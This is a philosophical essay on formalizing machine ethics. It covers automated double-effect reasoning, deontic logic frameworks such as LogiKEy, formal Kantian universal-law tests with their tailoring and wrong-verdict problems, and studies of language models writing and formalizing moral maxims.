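Each hospital code contains at most two commands. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalizes a more general principle about acts with both good and bad effects. Roughly, such an act is permissible if the harm is neither intended nor a means to the good, and the good clearly outweighs the harm.

Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, combines obligation with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends at a given time. It also has rules for which events start and stop which states of affairs. Let Γ be the background information, and read Γ ⊢ p as "p is provable from Γ" and Γ ⊬ p as "p is not provable from Γ". An action passes if it meets these conditions:

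- F1: the action isn't forbidden.
- F2: the total utility of the states it starts, minus that of the states it ends, exceeds a threshold γ up to some time horizon.
- F3a: the agent intends at least one good effect.
- F3b: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for every bad effect f. In words, nobody can prove that agent a intends at time t that f hold at a later time y. (A similar clause covers the loss of good things.)
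- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one.

A further condition, that the agent would rather not have to perform the action, is left for future work because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

As printed, the formula for F1 requires that nobody can prove that the action is *not* forbidden, which would exclude obviously innocent acts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord presumably mean that nobody can prove that it is forbidden. That condition is weaker than the 2006 standard, which required a proof that the action is permissible. An action the code doesn't mention passes F1, and a bad intention nobody has recorded passes F3b.

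To test whether a bad effect is a means to a later good one, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete from Γ every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect, then check whether the good effect still comes about. They try this on two trolley cases. The first resembles Bentzen and Lindner's tram case in that the agent can switch a runaway trolley away from two people and towards a third. With the statements about the third person deleted, switching still saves the two, so the death is only a side effect. In the second case, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. With the statements about that person deleted, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means.

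The software also found that switching passes every condition and pushing fails F4. Each scenario needed fewer than 40 background formulas. Simulating the switch took 1.1 seconds, simulating the push took 0.8, and the other checks for both cases took about a second. The utilities were −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, with γ at 0.5. This arithmetic works only if preventing a death counts as ending one, because the two people are still alive when the agent acts.

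Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition of "means" is far from perfect and becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. This is a serious limitation in medicine. Suppose an antibiotic makes a patient nauseous today and cures her next week. Deleting every statement about the patient also deletes the statement that she is cured, so the nausea counts as a means to the cure, and a robot following the doctrine may not give her the antibiotic.

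Later work extended the calculus. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a version that allows self-sacrifice. An agent may use harm as a means if it knows the harm will fall only on itself, so it may jump in front of the trolley but not push someone else. *Strength Factors* (2017) adds a way to represent uncertainty, which the 2017 system couldn't do. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers a machine that has to solve an ethical problem when other machines send it inconsistent reports.

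Reasoning about beliefs also required a special theorem prover. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that the killer is Moe. A prover that treats "knows" like any other predicate can substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and conclude that the detective does know that the killer is Moe, which is a contradiction. The group's program, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each statement about knowledge or belief with a single opaque symbol before calling an ordinary prover. It then applies the rules for knowledge and belief separately, and repeats both steps until it finds a proof or can go no further.

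### Changing the logic as well as the code

A chosen code can still lead to absurd conclusions if it is paired with the wrong logic. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) present LogiKEy, a framework for comparing logics as well as codes. They don't think anyone has found the best deontic logic, or will soon. LogiKEy therefore has three layers (logics, moral or legal theories, and applications), and its users can go back and change a lower layer when a problem appears in a higher one.

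LogiKEy does all of this in higher-order logic, the language of Isabelle/HOL. It treats a sentence of a deontic logic as a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. For example, "possibly p" becomes the function that returns true at a world w if p is true at some world accessible from w. Åqvist's system E, a dyadic deontic logic, takes about 30 lines to encode in full. Benzmüller and colleagues require a proof that each translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. The user can then run Isabelle's existing provers and Nitpick on the translation.

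Their data-protection example shows why the choice of logic matters. A company holds personal data about a European called Peter. The first and third statements below come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the second from an agreement with the customer:

1. The company ought to process the data lawfully: O lawful.
2. It ought to keep the data if it processes them lawfully: O(lawful → ¬erase).
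3. If it processes them unlawfully, it ought to erase them: ¬lawful → O erase.
4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully: ¬lawful.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply O¬erase, and the last two imply O erase. Axiom D doesn't allow both, so the statements are contradictory and everything follows from them. Isabelle even proves that somebody ought to kill Mary, another person in the example.

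System E ranks worlds from better to worse, and the rules become conditional obligations such as O(erase | ¬lawful). Nitpick now finds a model of all four statements and a countermodel to the claim about Mary. But if the data are protected at every world, system E still implies the plain obligation O¬erase, because at the best worlds the company processed them lawfully. A program handling Peter's case therefore has to query what the company ought to do *given* that it broke the rule.

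Benzmüller and colleagues want to put such a reasoner between a machine's planner and its actions, to assess critical actions before the machine carries them out. The planner can be a neural network or a logic program. LogiKEy isn't limited to codes that people have simply chosen, since its case studies include the Isabelle version of Gewirth's argument. But its tools don't suit every logic. When a student tried a logic of agency with time, the model finder didn't respond, because that logic requires infinite models and the tool searches only finite ones. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes the method's use in the classroom.

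In LogiKEy, people compare the logics. The philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst has sketched a robot that would do this itself. It combines the principles of the earliest deontic logic, which Ernst Mally published in 1926, with each of seven logics that treat "if … then" differently. It then tests each combination on four formulas:

- A → OA: whatever is true is obligatory. (Undesirable.)
- OA → A: whatever is obligatory is true. (Undesirable.)
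- O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB): if one of two things is obligatory, then one of them in particular is. (Undesirable.)
- OA → ¬O¬A: nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. (Desirable.)

A theorem prover and countermodel finders work on these formulas at the same time. The robot accepts a logic once it has proved the desirable formula and refuted the other three. Only one of the seven logics, KR, passes. KR is a relevance logic, a type that is stricter than ordinary logic about when one statement implies another.

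The robot's standards are fixed, however, and people have to supply them. Lokhorst suggests that one might add a ban on deriving an "ought" from an "is". He notes that only one of the seven combinations, the one based on a relevance logic called R, meets this standard. But that combination fails the test that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so the robot would then reject all seven. Lokhorst also warns that KR and R are undecidable, so a robot could keep testing them forever, which would be fatal in a hospital. Finding an acceptable logic also doesn't settle whether the robot should end life support.

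### Checks on language-model agents

One practical reason Bringsjord and colleagues gave in 2006 for formalizing moral codes was that machines couldn't work directly with rules in English. Language models can, but some recent systems still keep an explicit check outside the model. *Springdrift* (2026) describes software that runs language-model agents and compares each request with norms written by the operator. The agent can't change these norms while it is running. Each norm has a strength, such as "required" or "ought", and one of 14 levels. Ethical norms rank highest at 6000, followed by legal norms at 5000. Professional norms are at 2000 and aesthetic norms at 500.

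In a worked example, a user asks the agent to send a client a report that the operator hasn't reviewed. The user's request counts as a professional requirement, while the operator's authority over such reports counts as a legal one. The legal norm outranks the request, so the verdict is "prohibited" and the agent refuses, giving that norm as its reason. The decision is easy to audit, but the verdict comes from a rule about legal norms, and the operator classified its own authority as a legal matter.

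*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes replacing such yes-or-no verdicts with degrees of compliance, so that a norm can guide a system that adjusts its behaviour continuously. Other projects apply logic at different points. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies deontic constraints to systems that learn from rewards, and *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) varies the logic used to verify a language model's reasoning.

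The doctrine of double effect is harder to apply to such models because it depends on intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so only the other complies with the doctrine. A checker can't distinguish the cars by their behaviour or by a utility function alone, because a system can value an outcome highly without intending to bring it about. The checker needs a "gray box", their term for a system that at least reveals its intentions and prohibitions. It could ask the system what it intends, but the check would then depend on an honest answer.

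### Who justifies the code?

There is a good case for leaving the justification to people, since a hospital doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree about Kant or Gewirth before it forbids its robots to kill patients for their organs. Patients and regulators can read the moral code. Bringsjord and colleagues favour a style of proof that people can follow, so that overseers can see why a robot acted, and argue that proof is a better basis for trust than testing, because a robot can pass every test and still misbehave later. This is true only as far as the formal description is accurate, so a proof that r₁ may switch off a machine is no help if r₁ has confused two patients.

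The logic itself can favour some moral views, so the approach is less neutral than it appears. A Kantian who uses Horty's logic must express duties as a ranking of outcomes, and standard deontic logic rules out genuine moral dilemmas.

Those who want to derive principles can reply that this approach still relies on intuition, only to choose the code rather than to judge individual cases. Hooker and Kim present their method as a way to avoid conflicting intuitions, and the hospital example is open to this objection. Bringsjord and colleagues describe O as more in line with current common sense, and say that the overseers will "(hopefully!)" have required O\*. If the overseers chose J\* instead, the same software would prove, just as rigorously, that r₁ ought to end the patient's life support.

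Hooker and Kim can at least argue against J\* on the grounds that killing the patient would violate their joint autonomy principle. A hospital could adopt that principle as its code and check robots against it, if someone first supplied the formal semantics that Hooker and Kim leave out. But the overseers would have to decide whether the argument for the principle is good enough, and if they accept the principle mainly because it forbids killing patients for their organs, they are relying on intuition.

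## Can a formal test yield moral content without intuition?

A derivation spares the overseers from relying on intuition only if nobody uses intuition during it. Intuition can most easily enter through the wording of the maxim, because somebody has to write the maxim before a universal law test can start.

### Describing the act

Singh gives the example of the maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some ..." There are so few John Does that lenders would go on trusting borrowers even if every John Doe lied, so the maxim passes the test. Singh accepts that it should fail, and that excluding it requires a definition of morally relevant circumstances, which the system doesn't have. Philosophers call this problem the tailoring objection.

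Hooker and Kim's rule of maximal generality handles the John Doe case quite well. He would lie just as readily if he had a different name, so his name isn't one of his reasons for lying, and the rule requires removing it from the plan. Establishing this requires some knowledge of his psychology but no moral opinion about lying.

The opposite trick is to leave something out. Olson points out that Karli, who murders Jan to get a job, could truthfully describe herself as destroying "a collection of cells", and that her maxim might then pass. Requiring generality doesn't exclude this description, because it is more general than "murder". But Karli's reasons also have to explain why she expects to get the job, and destroying a collection of cells doesn't explain that, since a lettuce is also a collection of cells and destroying one wouldn't get her the job. "Make sure that Jan can't take the job"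 would explain it, but that maxim fails because if everyone did this to their rivals, somebody would do it to Karli. In this case, requiring reasons to explain the act excludes the evasive description without any moral premise.

Maximal generality doesn't help with harm that plays no part in the agent's reasons. In Singh's example of a drone that might bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital, the purpose is to end the war. The commander would bomb the same factory if it stood in an empty field. Maximal generality therefore requires leaving the hospital out of the plan, although most people would want to discuss it first. Hooker and Kim could still catch the harm with their joint autonomy principle, which concerns an act's effects on other people's plans, however the agent describes the act. Singh and Olson have only the universal law test, so they would miss the harm to the hospital.

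Olson's remedy for tailoring is to remove circumstances from maxims. John Doe's maxim becomes "lie to get easy money", which fails as it should. But a purpose can be tailored too. Suppose Karli wants money for a week's birdwatching in the Faroe Islands. Under the universal law, everyone with that purpose would make a false promise, and lenders would barely notice. Her maxim would still fail in Olson's printed proof, but only because the proof assumes that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. With a more believable premise, her maxim would pass because its purpose is so narrow, and that purpose may be sincere.

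The Kantian philosophers Onora O'Neill and Barbara Herman have tried to say which descriptions count. O'Neill distinguishes an agent's specific intentions from the underlying ones, and treats only the underlying ones as maxims. The philosopher Scott Forschler finds this distinction unhelpful in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”*. He argues that an intention is underlying only relative to another intention, and that we can always imagine someone whose most basic maxim is bad.

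Herman answers that people bring "rules of moral salience" to a situation. Sanwoolu (2025) explains in *Kantian deontology for AI* that these rules, which people learn through moral education, direct attention to features that need moral thought but don't give verdicts. A commander following them would mention the hospital and not the colour of the factory's roof. That is the right result, but someone who has learned to notice hospitals has already learned a fair amount of morality before applying the test. Herman holds that the rules are grounded in the moral law itself, which would make them less of an outside addition to the test, though Sanwoolu doubts that Kant's texts support this. Olson cites both philosophers for the view that choosing a description probably requires moral judgement, and claims only to reduce the amount of intuition that people must encode.

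### Wrong verdicts

Critics of Kant have long pointed to harmless maxims that seem to fail his universal law test. Singh mentions a man who decides to marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him. If all men did this, the critics say, nobody would have children, so the maxim can't be a universal law. Kantians often reply that the maxim is badly worded and should start from his love for the other man, not from his being a man, since everyone could act on that version. Singh notes that one needs to know something about society to arrive at this wording, namely that people generally marry for love.

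A better defence keeps the wording unchanged. On the practical reading, a maxim fails only if its universal practice would defeat its purpose. The purpose here is to spend a life with a particular man, and the couple could do that even if nobody was having children. The critics have to assume that everyone must will the survival of the species, but the maxim doesn't commit the man to that.

This defence doesn't work for the driver who wants a quiet road, because universal practice would defeat the driver's purpose. The driver could add "if there is still room", but a thief can add a similar clause, as Hooker and Kim's example of the watch showed. According to Forschler, Herman rejected such repairs because they excuse free riders along with people who are merely sharing something out. Forschler thinks he can separate the two. People in general become more likely to get what they reasonably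 want as more people take quiet roads when there is room, but less likely as more people steal when they can get away with it. That distinguishes the driver from the thief, but only by comparing how well things go for everybody, which is no longer a test of consistency.

Vicious maxims that pass a formal test are a bigger problem. One of Forschler's examples is someone who rolls six dice every morning and, if they all come up six, kills one person that day, provided there is some personal advantage in it. The chance of six sixes is 1 in 46,656. Forschler argues that no number of people following this maxim would make it impossible for the dice-roller to achieve their ends, including profiting from an occasional murder.

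Korsgaard could answer that a killer also wants to be secure in what he gains. If everyone followed the maxim and always saw an advantage, nobody would be secure, because each person's risk of being murdered would be about 0.8% a year, or roughly one in three over fifty years. But if the killer uses ten dice, the risk falls to about 0.6 per 100,000 people a year, which is below the actual murder rate in most countries. The maxim then hardly affects anyone's security, yet under it the killer must still murder somebody if the dice fall that way.

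Hooker and Kim might say that the dice aren't a reason for killing anyone and should be left out of the plan. This works against someone who uses dice as an excuse, but not against someone who really wouldn't kill without the sixes. Forschler thinks many people follow maxims of this form in real life, when they damage the environment in ways that spread the harm thinly over many victims or that only might hurt someone. Joint autonomy is a better answer to the dice murderer, because he knows when he acts exactly whose plans he is about to end, but it helps less with thinly spread harm.

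Other maxims pass because they would be excellent if everyone followed them and are terrible otherwise:

- "When I want to drive somewhere, I will drive on the left, to arrive safely."
- "I will never use violence against anyone, to promote peace."
- "When people need help, I will divide the help needed by the number of people who could give it, and provide exactly that much."

The maxim of driving on the left passes the test because everyone would arrive safely if everyone followed it, but anyone who follows it in France will probably cause a crash. Under the helping maxim, ten people each give £100 towards a £1,000 operation, but one person's £100 won't pay for it if the other nine give nothing. Some Kantians told Forschler that nobody would adopt such a stupid maxim, since sensible people drive according to local custom. He agrees that sensible people do this, but then common sense is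 a better guide than the formula, which gives nobody a reason to switch to the sensible maxim once the stupid one has passed.

How much this matters depends on what passing the test is supposed to show. Hooker and Kim treat each of their principles as a necessary condition, so driving on the left in France can satisfy the generalization principle and still fail the utilitarian one. Singh's axiom never permits anything. Examples like these are the biggest problem for Olson's rule, because it makes a maxim permissible whenever no contradiction follows.

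### Are the background facts really non-moral?

A simple way to look for hidden moral premises is to replace every moral word in the background facts with a neutral one and see whether the argument still works.

| System and case | Facts it needs | Moral content |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker and Kim: stealing a watch | Many people want watches; shops would lock them up if thefts became common | None |
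| Hooker and Kim: joint autonomy | What other people plan to do, and which of their plans are ethical | Yes, in "ethical" |
| Singh: the lie | If everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it | None |
| Olson: the false promise | Others want travel money; promises work only if people believe them; people believe them only if nobody promises falsely | None, but the last is untrue |
| Olson: murder for a job | Killing a rival secures a job only if nobody kills you; someone else wants the job | None, once "kill" replaces "murder" |
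| Olson: never helping | Everyone wants leisure; nobody stays alive without help | None |
| Bentzen and Lindner: using people | Who is affected by each event, for better or worse | Yes, in "better or worse" |
| Fuenmayor and Benzmüller: Gewirth's rights | Everyone needs freedom and well-being to act; agents ought to seek what is necessarily good for them | Perhaps, in "ought" |

Olson's proof works just as well with "kill" in place of "murder", so it doesn't depend on "murder" meaning wrongful killing. "Steal" can likewise be replaced with "take without paying". Hooker and Kim can't remove "ethical" from the joint autonomy principle so easily, because the principle would then protect a burglar's plans from the police. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's "ought" is supposed to be merely instrumental, but their proof turns it into a duty for other people, as the discussion of Gewirth showed.

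The universal law tests do rather well on this question, because each of their premises is a claim about people that one could in principle check. Intuition can more easily influence which premises are selected. Olson gives each proof the two or three facts that lead to the expected verdict. Someone with different expectations could add that lenders ask for collateral, so they can lend without trusting a borrower's promises. Then the false promise might still get Karli her travel money even if everyone who wanted such money lied. Whether a premise is true is a factual question, but someone has to think of it first, and people usually look harder for facts when they dislike the verdict.

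The premises also depend on an unstated standard of likelihood. Forschler notes that a lying promise *could* succeed in a world of universal lying, since everyone might be extremely stupid, or a cosmic ray might hit a lender's brain at the right moment. Kantians ignore these possibilities because they are so improbable. Ignoring them is reasonable and isn't a moral judgement. But the formula forbids only what leads to a contradiction, and an improbable success isn't one.

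### Checking the results against moral convictions

Singh says the eight tests come from both moral intuition and the philosophical literature. Olson calls Karli's maxims "intuitively" or "clearly" impermissible before proving that they are. Both seem to rely on the intuition they wanted to avoid.

Most of Singh's tests don't concern particular acts, however. Singh treats "obliged to do A and B" like "obliged to do A and obliged to do B" because the English sentences seem to mean the same thing. Singh extends one person's obligations to everyone based on the philosopher David Velleman's argument that reason is equally accessible to all. The tests that most clearly depend on a conviction about right and wrong are the two about prohibiting conventional acts, such as false promising, and natural acts, such as killing.

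A conviction can also serve as a check without being a premise. Someone who builds a new kind of thermometer will probably test it in boiling water. If it reads 40°C, the thermometer is faulty, but if it reads 100°C, the reading still comes from the water and not from the builder's expectations.

But convictions about killing also helped determine the design. Singh and Olson both reject the logical reading of Kant's contradiction because it can't condemn murder, and choose the practical reading because they think it can. Someone who wanted to avoid moral intuitions entirely would have to defend that choice without mentioning murder. Korsgaard's argument that anyone who wills an end must also will the means could support such a defense. The requirement that maxims be well-formed depends even less on intuition, since Singh added it because the axiom was inconsistent without it.

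To tell whether a moral conviction serves only as a check on the formula, we can look at what a researcher does when the two conflict. Bentzen and Lindner kept their definitions even though these forbid Bob from giving Alice flowers for Celia's sake, a verdict few people would have predicted and even fewer would agree with. A researcher who always changes the formula to fit the conviction is doing roughly what the Andersons do, with fewer training cases and more elaborate rules. Olson proves verdicts for three maxims, all of them morally wrong, and chose the background facts separately for each. A match with intuition would have been hard to avoid under those conditions, so it is weak evidence.

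### Why should anyone avoid the inconsistency?

Even if a test survives all of this, and Karli learns that her maxim contradicts itself when universalized, she could still ask why she should care. Korsgaard answers that a person needs a unified will to act at all. Forschler quotes her as saying that you could find yourself in anybody's shoes, so the law has to let you "maintain your integrity, in any situation, come what may". On this view, people who act on principles that they would have to drop in someone else's position lack a coherent set of values and are to that extent less than full agents.

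David Enoch objected to this whole strategy in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose having a unified will is part of what it means to be an agent. A "shmagent" is just like an agent except that it doesn't aim at unity. If Korsgaard tells Karli that she isn't really acting, Karli can reply that she is happy to be a shmagent. Karli needs a reason to prefer agency, and a definition of agency can't give her one. Similarly, someone who never tries to checkmate the opponent may not really be playing chess, but this doesn't give anybody a reason to play chess.

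Korsgaard replies that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. People can't avoid choosing, and deciding to be a shmagent would itself be a choice. Enoch objects that being unable to leave a game doesn't make its aims worth caring about. Korsgaard seems right that nobody can opt out of some standards, such as taking the means to one's ends, because without them there would be no choice. But the universal law requires far more. People who borrow money on false promises plan ahead, choose effective means and spend the money, and it is hard to believe that they are failing to act.

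The question changes for a machine because its designers can build it to reject maxims that fail the test. Sanwoolu argues that this is enough. AI systems lack the free will and autonomy that Kant required of moral agents, but a young child can also follow a parent's rule against lying without being a full moral agent. A machine built this way is constrained but not accountable. This approach is sensible, but Enoch's question then applies to the designers, who still need a reason to choose this test over another.

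Forschler accepts that moral judgements must be consistent, and argues that the universal law formula tests for the wrong kind of consistency. The right kind, in his view, is what philosophers call supervenience: if an act is permissible for one agent with certain circumstances and purposes, it is permissible for any other agent with the same ones. Write M(x) for "x follows the maxim" and W for "I will that". Forschler contrasts two conditions:

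- Universal law: W ∀x M(x), where x ranges over everyone in one world.
- Supervenience: ∀x W M(x), where x ranges over every possible agent in every possible world.

The order matters, as it did with "everyone lies to someone". Under the universal law formula, I consider acting in a world where everybody will adopt my maxim if I do. This adds a false circumstance, since my choice doesn't control other people. Kant said that a categorical imperative can't depend on contingent conditions, so Forschler concludes that the formula violates Kant's own requirement. He also thinks Korsgaard's remark about anybody's shoes supports supervenience rather than the formula.

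His distinction explains the error in Hooker and Kim's claim that to choose for oneself is to choose for everyone. The universality of reason establishes only supervenience, but their claim requires universal law, where everyone acts at once.

Kantians can defend the imagined world by saying that asking "what if everybody did that?" exposes people who rely on the restraint of others, such as the false promiser and the thief. This seems to me the formula's real attraction, but it only explains why some maxims should fail. It doesn't explain why a maxim that passes should be permissible. Driving on the left passes, for example, but is wrong where everyone else drives on the right.

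Forschler would replace the universal law formula with a test of how likely people are to achieve their rational ends if any number of others follow the maxim. He admits that this might turn Kantian ethics into a kind of consequentialism. He also claims that the formula, properly used, never rejects an innocent maxim, because anyone who can will that each possible agent follow a maxim can will that they all do. That doesn't follow, since I can will that any particular driver take the quiet road without being able to will that every driver take it.

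### The particularist objection

Particularists deny that general principles can settle which facts matter. Sanwoolu uses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy:

1. If you are causing someone pain, you are doing something wrong.
2. If the pain is a legal punishment for a recognised offence, you aren't.
3. If the person being punished was unjustly convicted, you are after all.

Each new fact reverses the verdict. If these were ordinary conditionals, the first two would contradict each other in every case of legal punishment, so a machine would need a logic that allows exceptions, such as the default logic that Powers considered. Dancy's complaint would mostly remain even then, because the universal law test applies to a maxim that someone has already formulated, and nothing in the test requires them to mention the punishment or the conviction.

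Sanwoolu replies with Sabina Vaccarino Bremner's account of judgement, in which people revise their maxims as they go. Suppose I promised Toby $5,000 under duress. I start from "I will always keep my promises", notice the duress, and revise the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress. Then I test the new version, which Sanwoolu thinks everyone could surely act on.

I'm not so sure, because the result depends on where the maxim begins. If everyone broke promises made under threat, people who threaten others would stop accepting promises and demand the cash. So if my maxim is to promise insincerely in order to get away, it would defeat its own purpose if everyone followed it. If my maxim is only to keep my $5,000 afterwards, it passes. Both maxims describe what I did, and Bremner's account gives no way to choose between them.

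Particularists are right that a formal test can't find the relevant facts, but it can still reject some of the exceptions that people propose. Suppose I revise my maxim to allow breaking promises whenever they become inconvenient. If everyone adopted this maxim, nobody would accept my promises, so I couldn't get what I wanted by making them.

### Who writes the maxim?

In the formal proofs, the researchers write the maxims themselves. Singh leaves an automatic parser for this to future work, and suggests that machine learning might help. Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, show what can go wrong when people write maxims by hand. They take a generalization principle from Kant, similar to Hooker and Kim's, and apply it to language technology, including a question-answering program that returns a low-confidence answer. They list two reasons for returning it: the user doesn't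 know the answer, and the user will trust the program's output. If all such programs returned low-confidence answers, users would stop trusting them, so the second reason would no longer hold.

The program had no such reasons. Prabhumoye and colleagues wrote them for it, and chose reasons a swindler would have. If the reason had been "a best guess helps users more often than silence does", the behaviour might well have passed. Prabhumoye and colleagues also apply the principle to filters that detect hate speech from superficial wording. If everyone used these filters, people would learn to rephrase their insults, and the filters would become useless. That is a good reason to build a better filter, but it doesn't make the existing one immoral.

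Language models can now write maxims on request. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes translating the categorical imperative into programming languages as one of the "obviously ludicrous" proposals of earlier machine ethics. He says AI systems at the time were nowhere near having the moral perception that even basic moral skill requires, but he thinks the best current models have it and probably reason about morality better than the median human. If he is right, they could supply what Singh's system lacks. But these models learned which features of a situation matter from human writing and further training, so the maxims they write may contain much human intuition that nobody explicitly entered.

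In 2024, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to find the maxim of Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first proposed that Harry would use the oven even though it wastes energy, and rejected this because universal waste would deplete resources. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, it offered three:

- Using whatever appliances are available, regardless of efficiency: probably fails.
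- Using this oven because he can't afford a better one: could pass or fail, depending on the framing.
- Using it this once while working towards something more sustainable: more likely to pass.

Sanwoolu takes the mention of poverty as a sign that Gemini can perform the task of practical judgement, but concedes that it reasoned about consequences. However, Gemini gave no grounds for deciding which maxim was Harry's, and the verdict on the bread depends entirely on that. The evidence is also a single conversation, which gives no accuracy figure, and the model is now old.

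Asking for an explanation may not settle which maxim an agent is acting on, even when the agent is the model itself. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) gave models more than 600 trolley problems. Their step-by-step reasoning appealed to duties more than their later explanations did. A Kantian test of a model's maxim could therefore give different results depending on whether the maxim is taken from the reasoning or the explanation.

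Some researchers control the wording through the prompt. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) has a model turn a moral value into a precept that fits several situations and names no particular participants. Such an instruction would remove names like John Doe, but the model still starts from a moral value that someone has supplied. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the model Gemma-4 31B extracts dilemmas from a text and writes the competing duties as constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether constraints can all be true together. The prompt includes an instruction to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, for instance by asserting a statement for one and its negation for the other. A contradiction that Z3 finds may therefore come from the prompt rather than the situation.

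*NL2LOGIC* (2026) describes a method for translating English into first-order logic. The method produces almost no syntax errors and improves semantic accuracy by 30% on three collections of non-moral problems. The semantic figure matters more here because a grammatical formula can still mean the wrong thing.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* is closer to ethics. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translated 103 short arguments into several logics, and Isabelle checked whether the conclusions followed. Forty-seven of the arguments used patterns typical of bioethics. The best combination, GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, produced a verified argument in 80 cases (77.67%). But these arguments start from moral principles. In one, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the premises include "You should respect others' autonomy." When a proof failed,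 the model could add premises and try again, up to three times. In the fever case, the proposed premise was roughly that one ought to treat if saving the patient's life is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer applies. This is close to the moral conclusion the argument was supposed to reach. The 77.67% therefore measures how often the model could complete a valid argument, not how often it described a case correctly.

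Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, had twelve models recover the premises or conclusions of arguments from philosophy encyclopedia articles. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect and both omissions and wrong additions lower the score. In a second round, five models reached 0.65 to 0.68 with their best prompts, so much of the original shortfall came from the question format. Removing the source passage often improved the results, which suggests that the models remembered the arguments. Kierans and colleagues add that almost nobody tests whether models can pick out what matters morally in a *new* situation, which is the skill that writing a maxim requires.

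A test of universal law is also of little use if a model writes a different maxim each time someone rephrases the question. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters about moral scenarios from a fixed ethical standpoint, such as deontology, and varied only the framing. Human annotators and Gemini-based agents translated the answers into modal logic, and up to 78% of the pairs they compared contradicted each other. Some of the contradictions may come from the translation, and the best current models may do much better.

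### An experiment

The dispute about intuition is partly empirical, but nobody seems to have run the following experiment. Researchers would first fix the definitions and background facts, then choose cases that nobody had used to develop the test, with equal numbers of harmless and wrong acts. People with opposed moral views and several language models would each write a maxim for every case without seeing the formulas. The cases should include some that people disagree about, such as eating meat or breaking a strike, because everyone already agrees about false promises.

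If opponents wrote equivalent maxims and the test gave the same verdict on each, the verdict would depend little on anyone's intuitions. If the verdicts followed the writers' prior opinions, intuition would have entered through the wording. The researchers could also reword the cases with little extra work. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) already tests models' decisions in a similar way, using logically equivalent versions of 14 dilemmas from medicine, law, war and other fields. The researchers should also promise in advance not to change the definitions when they dislike a result, since otherwise their own intuitions would decide the outcome.

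## Can modal logic express what deontologists mean?

Even if everyone agreed on the wording of a maxim, someone would still have to translate it into symbols, which might change its meaning. Philosophers take this risk because symbols have benefits.

### What the symbols are good for

One benefit of modal logic is that it makes the scope of "possible" explicit. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, argues that machines such as self-driving cars should follow just law rather than anybody's ethical preferences. Kant's test for a just law is whether it is possible for everyone to consent to it. With C(x) for "x consents", Wright writes this as ◇∀x C(x), which differs from ∀x ◇C(x). Suppose two farmers draw lots for a well, and each would accept the result only if he won. Each of them could consent, so ∀x ◇C(x) is true, but they could not both consent, so ◇∀x C(x) is false.

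Symbols also allow a program to output reasons along with its verdict. When one of Wright's programs judges a shooting, it lists the definitions the shooting meets (murder and self-defence), the exception that applies (self-defence overrides the murder rule) and the verdict (permissible). Hooker and Kim's machine would likewise explain an act by citing the action plan behind it.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that people need such explanations before they can justifiably trust a machine. They imagine a hospital robot that has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but would then have too little to reach its charging station. If other emergencies are likely, maximizing expected utility could lead the robot to leave the patient and recharge, and people who saw it leave would stop trusting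 it. Baum and colleagues instead want the robot to have explicit, ranked principles, and to use a formal theory of argument both to decide and to explain its decision.

The other benefits are that provers expose hidden premises and that model finders produce countermodels. Parent and Benzmüller show both with Åqvist's system E, the dyadic logic that ranks worlds from better to worse. They test it on the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion": for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. They use a shorter version with three populations:

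- A: everyone has an excellent life.
- A+: the same, plus some extra people whose lives are worse but still worth living.
- B: as many people as in A+, all equally well off, with an average slightly above that of A+ but below that of A.

It seems plausible that A is better than B, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that B is better than A+. In system E, "A+ is at least as good as A" becomes P(A+|A+ ∨ A), which means that A+ is permitted in a choice between the two. "B is better than A+" becomes P(B|B ∨ A+) ∧ O(¬A+|B ∨ A+).

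If "at least as good as" is transitive, the three judgements are inconsistent, because B would be at least as good as A. Sledgehammer proves this, and Nitpick finds a model of all three judgements without transitivity. Some philosophers had already proposed giving up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller found that the judgements are consistent with a weaker condition, acyclicity, which only rules out cycles where each option is strictly better than the next. For example, ranking A above B and B above A+ creates no such cycle if A+ and A are equally good.

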